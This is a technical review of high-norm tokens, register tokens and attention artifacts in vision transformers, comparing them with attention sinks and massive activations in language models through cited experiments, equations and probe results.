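# High-Norm Tokens and Registers in Vision Transformers, and Whether They Share a Cause with Attention Sinks in Language Models

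## What are high-norm tokens, attention sinks and registers, and what would a shared cause mean?

A vision transformer is a neural network that processes an image as a sequence of small square patches, much as a language model processes text as a sequence of words and word pieces. Each patch becomes a vector, called a patch token, which the network updates layer by layer. In many trained vision transformers, a few patch tokens, mostly from uniform background, end up with vectors far longer than the others. These are called high-norm tokens, because the norm of a vector is its length. They often attract attention from the rest of the image, and they spoil the maps used to see which parts of an image a model relies on. In *Vision Transformers Need Registers*, Darcet, Oquab and colleagues (2023) described the effect and found that it disappeared from the patch tokens when they trained models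 with a few extra input tokens, which they called registers. A register starts as a learned vector instead of an image patch, takes part in every layer, and is discarded after the last one.

Large language models put a disproportionate share of their attention on the first token of a text, largely regardless of which word it is. A token that receives attention in this way is called an attention sink. The first token usually also has massive activations, which are extremely large values in a few coordinates of its vector, so it looks much like a high-norm patch. Whether the two patterns share a cause depends on how the networks work and on what we mean by a cause.

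### How a vision transformer works

Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020) built the vision transformer in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* by changing the standard language architecture as little as possible. An image of $H$ by $W$ pixels is cut into squares of $P$ by $P$ pixels, which gives $N = HW/P^2$ patches. A 224 by 224 image with 16-pixel patches gives 196. A learned linear map turns the pixel values of each patch into a vector of $D$ numbers (1,024 in the "Large" size, ViT-L). Attention on its own ignores order, so the model learns a position embedding for each place in the sequence and adds it to the vector there. Another learned vector, the [CLS] token, goes in front of the patches. It starts without image content and gathers some in every layer, and its final state usually serves as the summary of the whole image.

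The tokens then pass through a stack of layers, 24 of them in ViT-L. Each layer has an attention step, which moves information between tokens, and an MLP step, which transforms each token separately:

$$z'_\ell = z_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attention}(\mathrm{LN}(z_{\ell-1})), \qquad z_\ell = z'_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}(\mathrm{LN}(z'_\ell))$$

Here $z$ stands for the vectors of all tokens and LN for layer normalisation. Each step adds its output to a running sum for each token, called the residual stream. A very large value that one layer adds therefore stays in the stream until a later layer adds its opposite. Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, observed this in the Llama and Qwen families of language models, where one or two early blocks add the massive activations and a few late blocks cancel them.

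The MLP consists of neurons, 4,096 per layer in ViT-L. Each neuron computes a weighted sum of a token's coordinates, passes it through a nonlinear function, and adds a fixed vector, scaled by the result, to the stream. A neuron with large output weights can therefore greatly increase a token's norm in a single layer.

Normalisation comes before each step, and it matters for everything that follows. Layer normalisation centres a vector, divides it by its spread and applies a learned scale and shift. Many language models use a simpler version:

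$$\mathrm{RMSNorm}(h) = \sqrt{d}\,\frac{h}{\lVert h \rVert}$$

where $d$ is the number of coordinates. Multiply $h$ by ten and the output does not change. The attention step gets only the direction of a token's vector, so a token cannot draw attention by sheer length. Length can still matter indirectly, because a long vector is rarely long in all coordinates at once. Take a vector of 1,024 coordinates in which one equals 1,000 and the others are about 1. After RMSNorm the large coordinate is about 32 and the others about 0.03. Almost everything specific to the token has gone, and any other token with the same spike comes out nearly identical. Sun and colleagues argue that language models make use of this: the massive activations give the sink token a nearly constant input to attention, whatever the text.

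### Attention, and what softmax rules out

Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, defined the attention step that both kinds of model use. Learned matrices turn each normalised token into a query $q$, a key $k$ and a value $v$. The output for token $i$ is a weighted sum of the values of all tokens:

$$o_i = \sum_j A_{ij} v_j, \qquad A_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d_h})}{\sum_l \exp(q_i \cdot k_l / \sqrt{d_h})}$$

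The logit is the scaled product of a query and a key, each of which has $d_h$ coordinates. The softmax function turns logits into weights. A layer runs several such heads in parallel (16 in ViT-L), each with its own matrices, and another matrix combines their outputs.

Softmax weights are always positive and sum to one, so a head has no direct way to ignore every token. If there are five tokens and all their logits are 0, each token gets 20% of the attention, and the head adds the average of the five values whether or not that average is useful. If the logits are instead 6, 0, 0, 0, 0, then since $e^6 \approx 403$ and $e^0 = 1$, the first token gets $403/407$, or about 99%, and each of the others gets about 0.25%. If the first token's value vector is zero and the others have length 1, the output has a length of at most 0.01, so the head contributes almost nothing for that query.

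If the logits stayed the same but the first token had a value vector of ordinary length, the attention weights would not change, but the head would add nearly the same vector to every token that attends this way. *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks* (Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) separates these two cases, here called the no-op sink and the broadcast sink.

Vision models differ more in training than in architecture. *DeiT III* (Touvron, Cord and Jégou, 2022) gives a recipe for supervised training, in which the model learns to predict human-made labels. CLIP, from OpenAI, and its open-source counterpart OpenCLIP train an image network and a text network together, so that a picture and its caption get similar vectors. DINO and its successor DINOv2 are self-supervised, which means they use neither labels nor captions. In both, a student network learns to match the output of a teacher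 network, a slowly updated copy of the student, on differently altered views of one image. DINOv2 is also trained to predict the content of patches hidden from it. Darcet and colleagues tried registers on one model of each type, and say they could not fully determine which aspects of training produce the anomalies.

### Four things that are easy to confuse

| Term | What is unusually large | Compared with |
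|---|---|---|
| High-norm token | the length of one token's vector | other tokens in the same model |
| Outlier channel | one coordinate of the residual stream | other coordinates |
| Attention sink | the attention one token receives from many others | attention to other tokens |
| Artifact | one spot in an attention map or feature map | the rest of the map |

These phenomena often occur together, so many papers use the terms interchangeably, but each can occur without the others. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (2024) gives a clear example from a ViT-L trained by masked autoencoding, a method in which the model reconstructs hidden parts of an image. In that model, coordinate 927 is large in every token, so it is an outlier channel but does not distinguish any token from the rest. The term "massive activation" is narrower and applies only when a few channels are extreme in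 a few tokens.

Researchers choose different cut-offs for "high-norm". Darcet and colleagues chose a norm of 150 for DINOv2's giant model after seeing that the norms fell into two groups. In *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?*, Baxevanakis, Karageorgis and colleagues (2026) used the top 2% of tokens in each model for their probing tests. A percentile rule is easier to apply across models, but it labels some tokens as outliers even when there is no gap in the norms.

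Fesser and colleagues define a sink by attention alone. Position $s$ is an $\epsilon$-sink for a set of queries if $A_{is} \geq 1 - \epsilon$ for every query $i$ in the set. The first token in the softmax example qualifies with $\epsilon$ at about 0.01. The definition doesn't require a long vector or specify the sink's function.

"Artifact" is the least precise of the four terms because it can refer to a patch that stands out in either a feature map or an attention map. A feature map plots the norm of each output token, so an artifact there is a high-norm token by construction. An attention map usually plots the attention from [CLS] to each patch in the last layer, averaged over heads. Baxevanakis and colleagues found that the dominant artifact in the large DINOv2 model's attention map is at a patch with an ordinary norm. A bright patch in such a map also need not be a sink for other tokens,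 because the map shows attention from only one query, [CLS].

### Four meanings of "one shared cause"

Recent papers commonly claim that vision and language models show the same phenomenon. *Attention Sinks in VLMs Are Borrowed, Not Seen* (2026) describes language-model sinks as tokens whose key acts as a bias and whose value is near zero, and adds that vision transformers "show the same on high-norm patches". *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026), a survey, describes both the start token of language models and the background patches of vision transformers as having high attention and little information. In contrast, a blog post, *Anatomy of Attention Sinks in Vision Transformers*, identifies at least three mechanisms in vision transformers alone. Some of this disagreement is about words, because "the same cause" can mean four different things, and evidence for one may not settle the others.

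**The same components build the token.** This would gain support if, in both kinds of model, a few MLP neurons at a certain depth added the oversized vector, similar inputs activated those neurons, and silencing them kept the vector from appearing. It would lose support if the large values came from an MLP in one kind and built up through attention in the other, or if the inputs that triggered them had nothing in common. *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* (2026) traces GPT-2's sink to three interacting parts: a learned bias in the queries, the first MLP's transformation of the position encoding, and the structure of the key projection. Disrupting any one of them weakens the sink considerably. Other language models lack one or another of these parts and still have sinks. A vision transformer that differs from GPT-2 in this respect might therefore differ from it no more than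 other language models do, so comparing one model of each kind proves little.

**A shared cause could mean that a token's high norm leads it to attract attention in both kinds of model.** The direct test is to change a token's norm and see whether the attention it receives changes too. Such a change in both kinds of model would support a shared link, while sinks that survived the loss of the norm in one kind but vanished in the other would be evidence against it. Timing is weaker evidence, because a high norm and a sink that appear together could equally well have a common cause. In the language model Llama-2-7B, the first token's norm jumps at the layer where the sink appears, and *The Structural Origin of Attention Sink* (2026) treats the norm as a critical precursor of the sink. *Transient Reserves, Sink Dampers, and the Failure of Eigenvalue Reasoning* (2026) finds that massive activations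 appear two layers before the sink in GPT-2, one layer before it in Pythia, another language model, and at the same layer in Llama.

Experiments that alter the model show that sinks can persist when massive activations shrink. Sun and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter language models from scratch, some with an extra normalisation at the output of each block. The extra normalisation cut the largest activation from 3,818 to 520 but barely changed their measure of how widespread sinks are, which went from 46.0% to 44.7%. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026) cites a similar result, in which weakening the training signal on the value path shrank the massive activations but did not remove the sinks. Massive activations may well help to form sinks in ordinary language models, but these results suggest that they aren't necessary, so a vision model that had sinks without high norms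 would not break a general rule.

**The sink does the same job.** Evidence for this has to come from value vectors and the effects of altering them. If sinks in both kinds of model had near-zero values, and setting those values to zero changed nothing, both would be no-op sinks. A no-op sink in language and a broadcast sink in vision would count against a shared function. The existing descriptions are hard to reconcile. Darcet and colleagues suppose that vision models use redundant patches to store global information and retrieve it later. A head cannot retrieve information through a value vector of zero, although another head with different matrices could retrieve it from the same patch. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* instead treats the largest activations in a CLIP model as fixed biases, after a test that replaced them with zero or with their average. This test is useful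 in general because, if the average over many images works as well as the actual activation, the activation was not carrying information about the particular image.

**The same training pressure produces it.** This is the most general claim, because it can hold even if all the mechanisms differ. The obvious candidate is the softmax constraint, which both kinds of model share. A head's attention weights must sum to one, so when the best update is no update, training favours having somewhere to put the attention. This can be tested by training models that give heads another way to make no update, such as a gate on the head's output or an attention bias (a constant key and value built into the head). *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* reports that massive activations do not form in language models whose architecture supplies explicit biases. The same result in vision transformers would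 be evidence for a shared pressure. If high-norm patches still formed with such a bias, or formed under some types of vision training but not others, they would need another explanation, perhaps the storage that Darcet and colleagues propose.

*A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* infers from the variety of circuits that produce sinks that they meet a structural necessity. "Necessity" seems too strong to me, because Sun and colleagues could suppress sinks and massive activations separately without making the language model worse. Sinks may still meet a real need, but one that models can also meet in other ways.

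### Why a similar look or a similar remedy is weak evidence

An attention map isn't enough to distinguish these meanings. With logits of 6, 0, 0, 0, 0, it shows the same bright column whether the head adds nothing or adds a large vector to every token. Fesser and colleagues found both kinds of sink within a single DINOv2 model. Differences in where sinks appear don't settle the question either. A language model applies a causal mask, which stops each token from attending to later ones, so only the first token is visible to all the others. A vision transformer has no such mask, so any patch can serve as the sink. The same pressure could therefore produce sinks on the first token in text and on scattered background patches in images.

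Similarly, we can learn little about what two models were using their old tokens for by showing that extra tokens help both. A register is an ordinary position in the sequence with no part of the input to represent, and it can take over the role of a no-op sink as readily as that of a broadcast sink. In the DINOv2 model with registers, Fesser and colleagues found that the registers absorbed most of the attention that had gone to sinks, and that both kinds of sink appeared again among the registers. Adding an attention bias with a constant value is a more informative test, because the bias can absorb surplus attention or add a fixed vector but cannot carry information about a particular image. If adding one made the high-norm patches disappear, storing image content could hardly have been the main reason for them.

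## What do high-norm tokens contain, and which vision models produce them?

Darcet and colleagues found high-norm tokens while investigating why an object-finding method called LOST worked poorly with DINOv2. LOST finds objects without labels by comparing the features of image patches. On the VOC 2007 benchmark, it correctly located an object in 61.9% of images with features from the original DINO model, but in only 35.3% with features from a DINOv2 model, although DINOv2 does well at other tasks that need detailed features, such as estimating depth. To find the reason, they examined the model's output tokens. Most of their observations come from DINOv2's largest version, ViT-g ("giant"), which has 40 layers and 1.1 billion parameters.

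Baxevanakis and colleagues repeated these observations on publicly released models and extended them to other sizes and architectures. Their results for the giant model agree well with the original ones. Results for other models vary more, partly because the groups measured differently.

### Where high-norm tokens appear

Most patch tokens in DINOv2 giant leave the last layer with norms between 0 and 100, while a small group have norms roughly ten times as large. Tokens with norms above 150 make up 2.37% of the total, or about six patches in a 256-patch image. The norms begin to separate around layer 15 of 40. No high-norm tokens appear during the first third of training. Among six sizes of DINOv2, from Tiny to giant, only Large, Huge and giant had them.

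Darcet and colleagues propose that models store global information in redundant patches and retrieve it later. For this to be true, the patches must be redundant, their tokens must lose local content and gain global content, and later layers must use that global content. The evidence is strong for redundancy and weak for later use.

Darcet and colleagues measured redundancy by comparing each patch with its four neighbours immediately after the patch embedding. High-norm tokens came mostly from patches that closely resembled their neighbours, such as uniform background. No layer had yet mixed information between patches, so later processing cannot have created this resemblance. Baxevanakis and colleagues got the same result for the giant model, where high-norm patches were about 2.5 times as likely as others to lie in such areas. They found similar patterns in two smaller models, OpenCLIP-B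 and DeiT3-M (a medium-sized DeiT III).

Image content doesn't fully determine where the tokens appear, though. They are more common near the border than at the centre, and at some grid positions more than 20% of tokens exceed the cut-off. Darcet and colleagues attribute the higher frequency near the border to photographers' tendency to put their subject in the middle. But in the official DINOv2 model, the positions where these tokens are common also form vertical stripes, which photographers' habits would not explain.

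Darcet and colleagues traced the stripes to the position embeddings. During training, DINOv2 shrinks its 16 by 16 grid of embeddings to 7 by 7. The original code did this without antialiasing, the smoothing that lets every cell of a large grid contribute to a smaller one, so some columns received more of the training signal than others. With antialiasing, the stripes disappeared, but high-norm tokens still appeared more often near the border.

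Position embeddings alone can produce high-norm tokens. *One Policy for 100 Household Tasks* (2026), a report on a robot-control system, traced misplaced attention to SigLIP, the image-text model that processed the robot's camera images. One cell in SigLIP's grid of position embeddings has a norm of 313, mostly from one channel, against a mean of 22. The token at that cell so has a high norm before the first layer runs, whatever the image shows. In DINOv2's giant model, high-norm tokens appear more than a third of the way through the network, mostly on redundant patches. High-norm tokens in vision models therefore have at least two origins.

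### What linear probes recover from a single token

Darcet and colleagues used linear probes to test what the tokens contain. The probes predicted a token's position in the patch grid correctly for 41.7% of normal tokens and 22.8% of high-norm tokens, with average errors of 0.79 and 5.09 patches. When probes reconstructed the patch's pixels, the error was 18.38 for normal tokens and 25.23 for high-norm tokens. High-norm tokens had the larger error even though they tend to come from uniform patches, which ought to be easier to reconstruct than detailed ones.

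Baxevanakis and colleagues found a wider gap for the giant model, where a probe predicted position with 45.48% accuracy for other tokens and 7.60% for high-norm tokens. Even 7.60% is about a hundred times the rate of random guessing on a grid of 37 by 37 patches. But high-norm tokens occur more often in certain places, so a probe can beat random guessing by picking those places, even if the tokens retain no trace of their position.

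Both sets of results share a weakness. Each group describes training one probe per task and comparing its scores on normal and high-norm tokens. Because about 98% of tokens are normal, the probe mostly learns how normal tokens encode position and pixels, and it would miss the same information if high-norm tokens encoded it along other directions. A probe trained only on high-norm tokens would show whether they lack the information or encode it differently.

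To test for global information, Darcet and colleagues picked one token per image at random, either normal or high-norm, and trained a classifier to predict the image's class from that token alone. The table gives the accuracy on some of their datasets, with the [CLS] token for comparison.

| Dataset | Normal token | High-norm token | [CLS] token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft models | 17.1% | 79.1% | 87.3% |
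| Car models | 10.8% | 85.2% | 91.5% |
| Bird species (CUB) | 18.6% | 84.9% | 91.3% |
| Pet breeds | 47.8% | 94.1% | 96.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | 97.1% | 99.3% | 99.4% |
| Places205 | 53.1% | 55.1% | 66.4% |
| ImageNet | 65.8% | 69.0% | 86.0% |

The gap is widest on datasets whose classes are all varieties of one kind of object. A classifier can rarely identify an aircraft's model from a normal token, but it usually can from a high-norm token, even though that token's patch is probably background. The random choice of token cannot explain this gap, since it shifts the Aircraft scores by only about half a point.

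On ImageNet, the original study found a surprisingly small advantage of 3.2 points for high-norm tokens. Baxevanakis and colleagues tested the giant model and got 68.33% accuracy with high-norm tokens, almost the same as the original figure, but only 50.04% with normal ones. They trained their classifier on 200,000 images that each contained at least one outlier, and this set-up may explain much of the change. *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* (Jiang, Dravid and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar test on DINOv2-L, where accuracy on ImageNet was 84.5% with a high-norm token, 73.3% with a patch from the centre of the image, and 85.6% with [CLS]. All three groups therefore found that high-norm tokens had an advantage on ImageNet, ranging from about 3 to 18 points.

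### What a probe cannot show

These classification results show that a high-norm token is not the same vector in every image, since no classifier could identify an aircraft from a constant vector. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* interprets the largest activations in CLIP as fixed biases. The two findings are compatible because a few very large coordinates of a token can stay nearly constant across images while hundreds of small ones vary.

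A probe can easily find the image information in such a token, but that information may be hard for the network to use. Suppose that in the earlier example of a vector with one coordinate of 1,000, the small coordinates carried the image's class. A probe could ignore the large coordinate and read the class from the rest, but normalisation would shrink those small coordinates to almost nothing before they reached the next attention layer. The layer could compensate with large weights, though the probe doesn't reveal whether it does. *Modern Self-Supervised Vision Transformers Are Pareidolic* (2026) points out, in the case of probes for position, that no invertible map of the features changes what a linear regressor can predict, and stretching one coordinate a thousandfold is such a map.

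A probe score also doesn't measure how much information the features contain in total. Drexlin, Hense and Dippel (2026), in *Decoding Register Tokens Preserves Global Scene Details*, predicted an image's average colour from the features of a DINOv2 model trained with registers. A probe given the average of all patch tokens explained 73.5% of the variance, and adding the registers raised this to 82.0%. A separate probe given the complete set of patch tokens explained only 57.3%, or 66.3% with registers. The complete set contains at least as much information as its average, so its lower score must reflect the difficulty of fitting a much larger input. Drexlin and colleagues therefore interpret their results as showing what this kind of probe can extract.

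The global information could also be a by-product of attention, since every attention layer adds information from other tokens to each patch's residual stream. A patch with little content of its own might end up dominated by this information even if no later layer used it. The probes would then give the same results as if the model were storing the information for later use.

Deciding between these possibilities requires changing the tokens and seeing how the output changes. Jiang and colleagues identified the few neurons that create high-norm tokens in OpenCLIP-B and set them to zero, which lowered accuracy on ImageNet by about 20%. The model evidently depends on something at those positions, but it might depend only on the large, constant part of the vector and not on the information about the image. Swapping tokens between images can distinguish these two cases, and Fesser and colleagues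 did this for the value vectors of sinks.

### Are high-norm tokens limited to large models?

Darcet and colleagues observed a size threshold for high-norm tokens only within DINOv2, and presented the type of training as another factor. They also reported high-norm tokens in OpenCLIP and DeiT III at size B, which is well below 300 million parameters. Baxevanakis and colleagues later summarised one of the original claims as a rule that training models with more than 300 million parameters leads to high-norm tokens. They confirmed these tokens in large models but also found them in small ones, including OpenCLIP-B and DeiT3-S, which is less of a correction to the original work than their summary makes it seem.

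Even within DINOv2, differences between the giant model and the smaller released ones could come from training method as well as size. According to *Unlocking Generalization in Polyp Segmentation with DINO Self-Attention "keys"* (2025), the smaller models are distilled from the giant one, which means that they learned to imitate its outputs. This caveat may not apply to Darcet and colleagues' own comparison, which included Tiny and Huge models that are not among the released sizes.

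High-norm tokens still appear at large scale. *DINOv3* (2025) describes high-norm patches in the sky and other plain areas in a model with 7 billion parameters. *Xray-Visual Models* (2026) reports similar tokens in a large CLIP-style training run.

Whether small models produce outliers depends heavily on what counts as one. In OpenCLIP-B, the norms form two separate groups, as they do in DINOv2-giant. In DeiT3-S, most norms lie between 200 and 900, and a continuous tail reaches about 1,400. Baxevanakis and colleagues include DeiT3-S among the small models with outliers, but in their appendix they describe the effect on its feature maps as noise, not clear artifacts. The difference in norm is also much smaller than the tenfold difference in DINOv2-giant, since a token at 1,400 is less than twice as long as those at the top of the main group.

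For their probes, Baxevanakis and colleagues selected the top 2% of tokens by norm. This rule works well for DINOv2-giant, where 2.37% of tokens form a separate high-norm group. DINOv2-S, which they included as a contrasting case, has no separate group, so the rule selects the highest-norm tokens from a continuous range. The table compares the top 2% with all other tokens, and the pixel column gives the reconstruction error of the top 2% divided by that of the rest.

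| Model | Position, rest / top 2% | Pixel error ratio | ImageNet, rest / top 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2-giant | 45.48% / 7.60% | 2.7 | 50.04% / 68.33% |
| OpenCLIP-B | 6.76% / 8.19% | 1.7 | 59.22% / 69.48% |
| DeiT3-M | 7.53% / 7.05% | 1.9 | 69.18% / 78.96% |
| DINOv2-S | 28.05% / 19.18% | 1.4 | 55.61% / 57.00% |
| Swin-S | 19.44% / 13.38% | 0.9 | 74.12% / 76.16% |
| PVT-b2 | 37.84% / 100.00% | 1.3 | 69.29% / 63.54% |

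DINOv2-S is the most useful baseline for the other models because it has no distinct outliers. Its highest-norm tokens are still about nine points worse at predicting position and have 1.4 times the pixel error. Some loss of local information therefore goes with higher norm even in an ordinary distribution, so a gap between high-norm and other tokens doesn't prove that a model has a special class of tokens. The difference in ImageNet accuracy is more specific to models with outliers. It is 1.4 points in DINOv2-S, about 10 in OpenCLIP-B and DeiT3-M, and 18 in DINOv2-giant.

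The position results support the original claim less well than Baxevanakis and colleagues suggest. They write that outliers in the smaller models also do worse than normal tokens, but in OpenCLIP-B the outliers do better on exact accuracy, which the paper treats as the main measure. Their average distance from the right answer is worse, at 6.38 patches against 3.87 for normal tokens, and always guessing the centre of the image would give 5.35. This mixed result could arise if high-norm tokens often occurred in the same few positions, so that the probe was exactly right there and far off elsewhere.

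In DeiT3-M, exact accuracy differs by only half a point between normal and outlier tokens, and the positions predicted from outliers are slightly closer to the true ones on average. Position is hard to predict even from normal tokens in OpenCLIP-B and DeiT3-M, so outliers could not score much lower. Baxevanakis and colleagues attribute the higher scores of normal tokens in DINOv2 to its training on hidden patches, which rewards a model for keeping local detail. The loss of position information is clear only in the giant DINOv2 model, while the loss of pixel detail also appears in OpenCLIP-B and DeiT3-M.

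Swin and PVT are hierarchical vision transformers, which process an image at several resolutions and have no [CLS] token. Swin limits attention to small windows, and PVT merges patches in stages until only a 7 by 7 grid remains. Both have high-norm tokens. In Swin-S, these tokens cluster on meaningful regions and resemble their neighbours only a little more than average, and pixels can be reconstructed from them slightly better than from other tokens. In PVT-b2, they are not especially associated with redundant patches and are worse for classification.

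PVT-b2 has a perfect score for position in the table. Baxevanakis and colleagues attribute this to PVT's convolutions, which build local spatial structure into every stage, and they found that position accuracy rose steadily with norm. Another possible explanation is the cut-off, since two per cent of a 7 by 7 grid is about one token per image. If that token was usually in the same cell, a probe could predict the cell with little information from the token itself. Counting how often each cell exceeded the cut-off would show whether this happened. Either way, the account in which redundant patches lose local information and gain global information applies to some plain vision transformers, but not to every architecture with high-norm tokens.

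### Why the layer of measurement matters

Baxevanakis and colleagues measured norms at the output of the last layer, as Darcet and colleagues did in their main analysis. However, a token can have a high norm in the middle of the network and an ordinary one at the end, because a late layer can cancel what an earlier one added. Jiang and colleagues observed this in DINOv2-L, whose layers are numbered 0 to 23. The largest patch norm jumps at layer 17, stays high through layer 22, and drops in layer 23. They had to identify high-norm tokens at layer 22 because these tokens were hard to distinguish from the others at the output.

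This drop may explain the dominant spot in DINOv2-L's attention map. Baxevanakis and colleagues classed it as a high-attention token, not a high-norm one, because its norm in the feature map was ordinary. But the last layer computes attention from the output of layer 22, before the drop, while the feature map shows the output of layer 23, after it. The patch could therefore have had a high norm when it attracted attention and an ordinary one a layer later. It may also never have had a high norm. Tracking its norm through all the layers would distinguish these possibilities.

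For the same reason, a report of "no outliers" may apply only to the output. In DINOv2-S, Baxevanakis and colleagues found a few tokens whose key vectors in the last block were unusually long and whose query and value vectors were unusually short. Most of these tokens had ordinary norms at the output. In DINOv2-L, they saw a single patch in the upper left corner stand out in the keys of blocks 19 and 20, while the feature map as a whole became cleaner for a few blocks and then worse again. They found no pattern that held across all the models they examined.

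Which layer is measured also matters when comparing vision models with language models, because Llama and Qwen also cancel their massive activations in late layers. Someone who measured only the output could wrongly conclude that a language model has no massive activations, or that a vision model differs from it in more than how late the cancellation happens.

Some artifacts don't seem to involve high norms. *What DINO saw* (2026) summarises earlier work on patterns in vision features that depend mostly on a patch's position and hardly on the image's content. These patterns resemble the features the model produces for an empty input, and weak traces of them appear even in a DINOv2 model trained with registers. Their cause is unclear, although the position embeddings are an obvious candidate.

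### Why is DINO an exception?

DINO has clean attention maps and no outliers in its output norms, even though DINOv2 builds on it. The clean maps make it less likely that high-norm tokens appear in DINO's middle layers and disappear before the output, because such tokens would probably have attracted attention in the last layer.

Model size is one possible reason DINO has no outliers. Darcet and colleagues compared the output norms of a size-B DINO model with those of the much larger DINOv2-giant, but DINOv2-B has no outliers either. However, OpenCLIP and DeiT III do have outliers at size B, so size alone cannot explain why DINO differs from them.

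The training objective is another possible cause. Darcet and colleagues found no artifacts in a large model trained by masked autoencoding, and *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* found no massive activations in such a model, though it did find them in CLIP and DINOv2-L. Darcet and colleagues suggest this is because the masked autoencoding loss is computed on each patch separately and doesn't require a summary of the whole image, so the model doesn't need to set tokens aside for global information. This doesn't explain DINO, which is trained to produce a summary of the whole image but has no high-norm tokens. Adding a patch-level objective doesn't prevent them either, since DINOv2 has one and its large versions still have high-norm tokens.

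Shi, Yu and Yang (2026), in *Vision Transformers Need More Than Registers*, argue that high norms are a late symptom of a more general problem, which they call lazy aggregation. In their account, training on a label for the whole image gives a model no reason to keep information about an object on the object's own patches. Global attention lets the information spread to the background, which usually has more patches. To measure this, they found the patch token most similar to [CLS] and checked whether it lay inside the box around the main object. It did in 42.7% of images for a vision transformer trained on labels, and in 68.4% for a convolutional network, which has no global attention.

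Two of their experiments support the role of global attention and background patches. Restricting attention to small windows in every layer of a small vision transformer raised the score from 50.1% to 59.8% but lowered classification accuracy from 72.3% to 63.9%. Using larger patches, which left fewer background tokens, raised the score from 44% to 52% and lowered accuracy from 62% to 55%. They also changed how the model forms its summary, so that each channel drew only on the patches whose features were most stable under smoothing. This raised the label-trained model's score to 55.1% and removed its high-norm tokens.

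DINO had almost the same background bias as the label-trained model, with a score of 45.3%, but no high-norm tokens. Shi and colleagues take this as evidence that high norms are not the root cause of the bias, which seems right. It also means that the bias alone is not enough to produce high norms. The timing is consistent with this, since the bias was present from the start of training in their label-trained model, whereas high-norm tokens appeared in DINOv2 only after a third of training. Lazy aggregation may be one condition for high-norm tokens, but producing a few very long vectors must require something else, which DINO lacks.

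No experiment has isolated why DINOv2 produces high-norm tokens and DINO does not. The two differ in size, training data and objective at once, and Baxevanakis and colleagues also leave the source of the large norms open. Training DINO at size L or larger, for as long as DINOv2, would separate the effect of scale from that of the objective. If high-norm tokens appeared, DINO would be an exception only because its models were small or their training was short. If they did not, the cause would have to be DINOv2's data or its additions to the objective, and OpenCLIP and DeiT III would need a separate explanation, since they produce high-norm tokens without those additions.

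## What changes when a model is trained with register tokens?

Training with registers changes the input sequence of a vision transformer and leaves the rest of the architecture alone. A standard model starts from a [CLS] vector and $N$ patch tokens. With $n$ registers, it starts from

$$z_0 = [\,x_{\mathrm{cls}};\; r_1, \dots, r_n;\; x_1, \dots, x_N\,]$$

Each register $r_i$ is a vector of the same size as a patch token. Its input value is learned during training and is the same for every image. The registers join the sequence after the patch embedding, and every layer processes them like any other token, so they take in image content through attention. The model discards them after the last layer, so the training loss depends only on the [CLS] and patch outputs. Training therefore affects a register only through its influence on the tokens that attend to it.

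Darcet and colleagues report that four registers, the number they normally used, add under 2% to computation, and sixteen add up to 6%. In a ViT-L, four registers add only 4,096 parameters to about 300 million. The main burden is having to train a new model from scratch.

The idea came from machine translation. In *Memory Transformer*, Burtsev, Peganov and colleagues (2020) put trainable "memory" tokens in front of the sentence so that the model could store information about the whole sentence separately from the vectors of single words. BLEU, a score for overlap with human translations, rose from 24.65 to 25.07 with ten memory tokens and to 25.58 with twenty. In a smaller model, the gain was at most 0.16. When they removed the memory tokens from the trained twenty-token model, its score fell to 3.87, which they took as a sign that the memory was critical. But adding ten more tokens to the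 same model also cut the score, to 7.51, so part of the drop may come from using a different number of tokens than in training.

*Universal Transformers Need Memory* (2026) describes memory tokens and registers as the same architectural mechanism. They do enter the model in the same way, but Burtsev and colleagues pass the final memory vectors to the decoder that writes the translation, while Darcet and colleagues discard theirs. Darcet and colleagues also have a different motive. They argue that vision transformers already build such a memory on their own, out of background patches, and that registers only move it out of the image.

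### What improved, and by how much

Darcet and colleagues trained DeiT III (size B), OpenCLIP (size B) and DINOv2 (size L) with and without four registers. With registers, the high-norm tokens disappeared from the patch outputs of all three models. They then froze the models and trained linear probes on the features for classification on ImageNet, segmentation on ADE20k and depth estimation on NYUd. Segmentation assigns a class to every pixel. Its score, mIoU, is the overlap between predicted and true regions divided by the total area they cover, averaged over classes. Depth estimation is scored by error, so lower is better.

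| Model | ImageNet accuracy | ADE20k mIoU | NYUd error |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT III | 84.7 | 38.9 | 0.511 |
| DeiT III + registers | 84.7 | 39.1 | 0.512 |
| OpenCLIP | 78.2 | 26.6 | 0.702 |
| OpenCLIP + registers | 78.1 | 26.7 | 0.661 |
| DINOv2 | 84.3 | 46.6 | 0.378 |
| DINOv2 + registers | 84.8 | 47.9 | 0.366 |

Registers did not hurt performance, but they changed most scores only slightly. For DeiT III, the differences are close to zero on all three tasks. The clearest gains are in DINOv2's segmentation and OpenCLIP's depth estimation. The comparison gives one score per model and doesn't show how much scores vary between training runs, so differences of a tenth of a point mean little.

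Darcet and colleagues trained DINOv2-L with 0, 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 registers. One register was enough to remove the visible artifacts, and it gave most of the improvement in segmentation and depth estimation. Those tasks seemed to have an optimal number of registers, whereas ImageNet accuracy kept improving with more. Since one register had already removed the visible artifacts, the later gains suggest that the model also used the extra registers for something else, perhaps just more computation.

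### Why object discovery gained so much more

Registers had the largest effect on LOST, the object-finding method that had led Darcet and colleagues to the problem. In *Localizing Objects with Self-Supervised Transformers and no Labels*, Siméoni, Puy and colleagues (2021) based LOST on the assumptions that patches of an object resemble each other more than they resemble the background, and that the object covers less area than the background. A patch on the object should therefore have few similar patches in the image.

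LOST takes a feature vector $f_p$ for each patch from the last attention layer, usually its key, and counts patches $p$ and $q$ as similar if $f_p^\top f_q \geq 0$. The patch with the fewest similar patches becomes the first seed. LOST then adds further seeds that are similar to the first and among the 100 or so patches with the fewest similar patches. It marks every patch $q$ for which $\sum_s f_q^\top f_s \geq 0$, where the sum runs over all seeds $s$, and draws a box around the connected region of marked patches that contains the first seed. The score, CorLoc, is the percentage of images in which the intersection of this box with a labelled object's box is more than half the area of their union.

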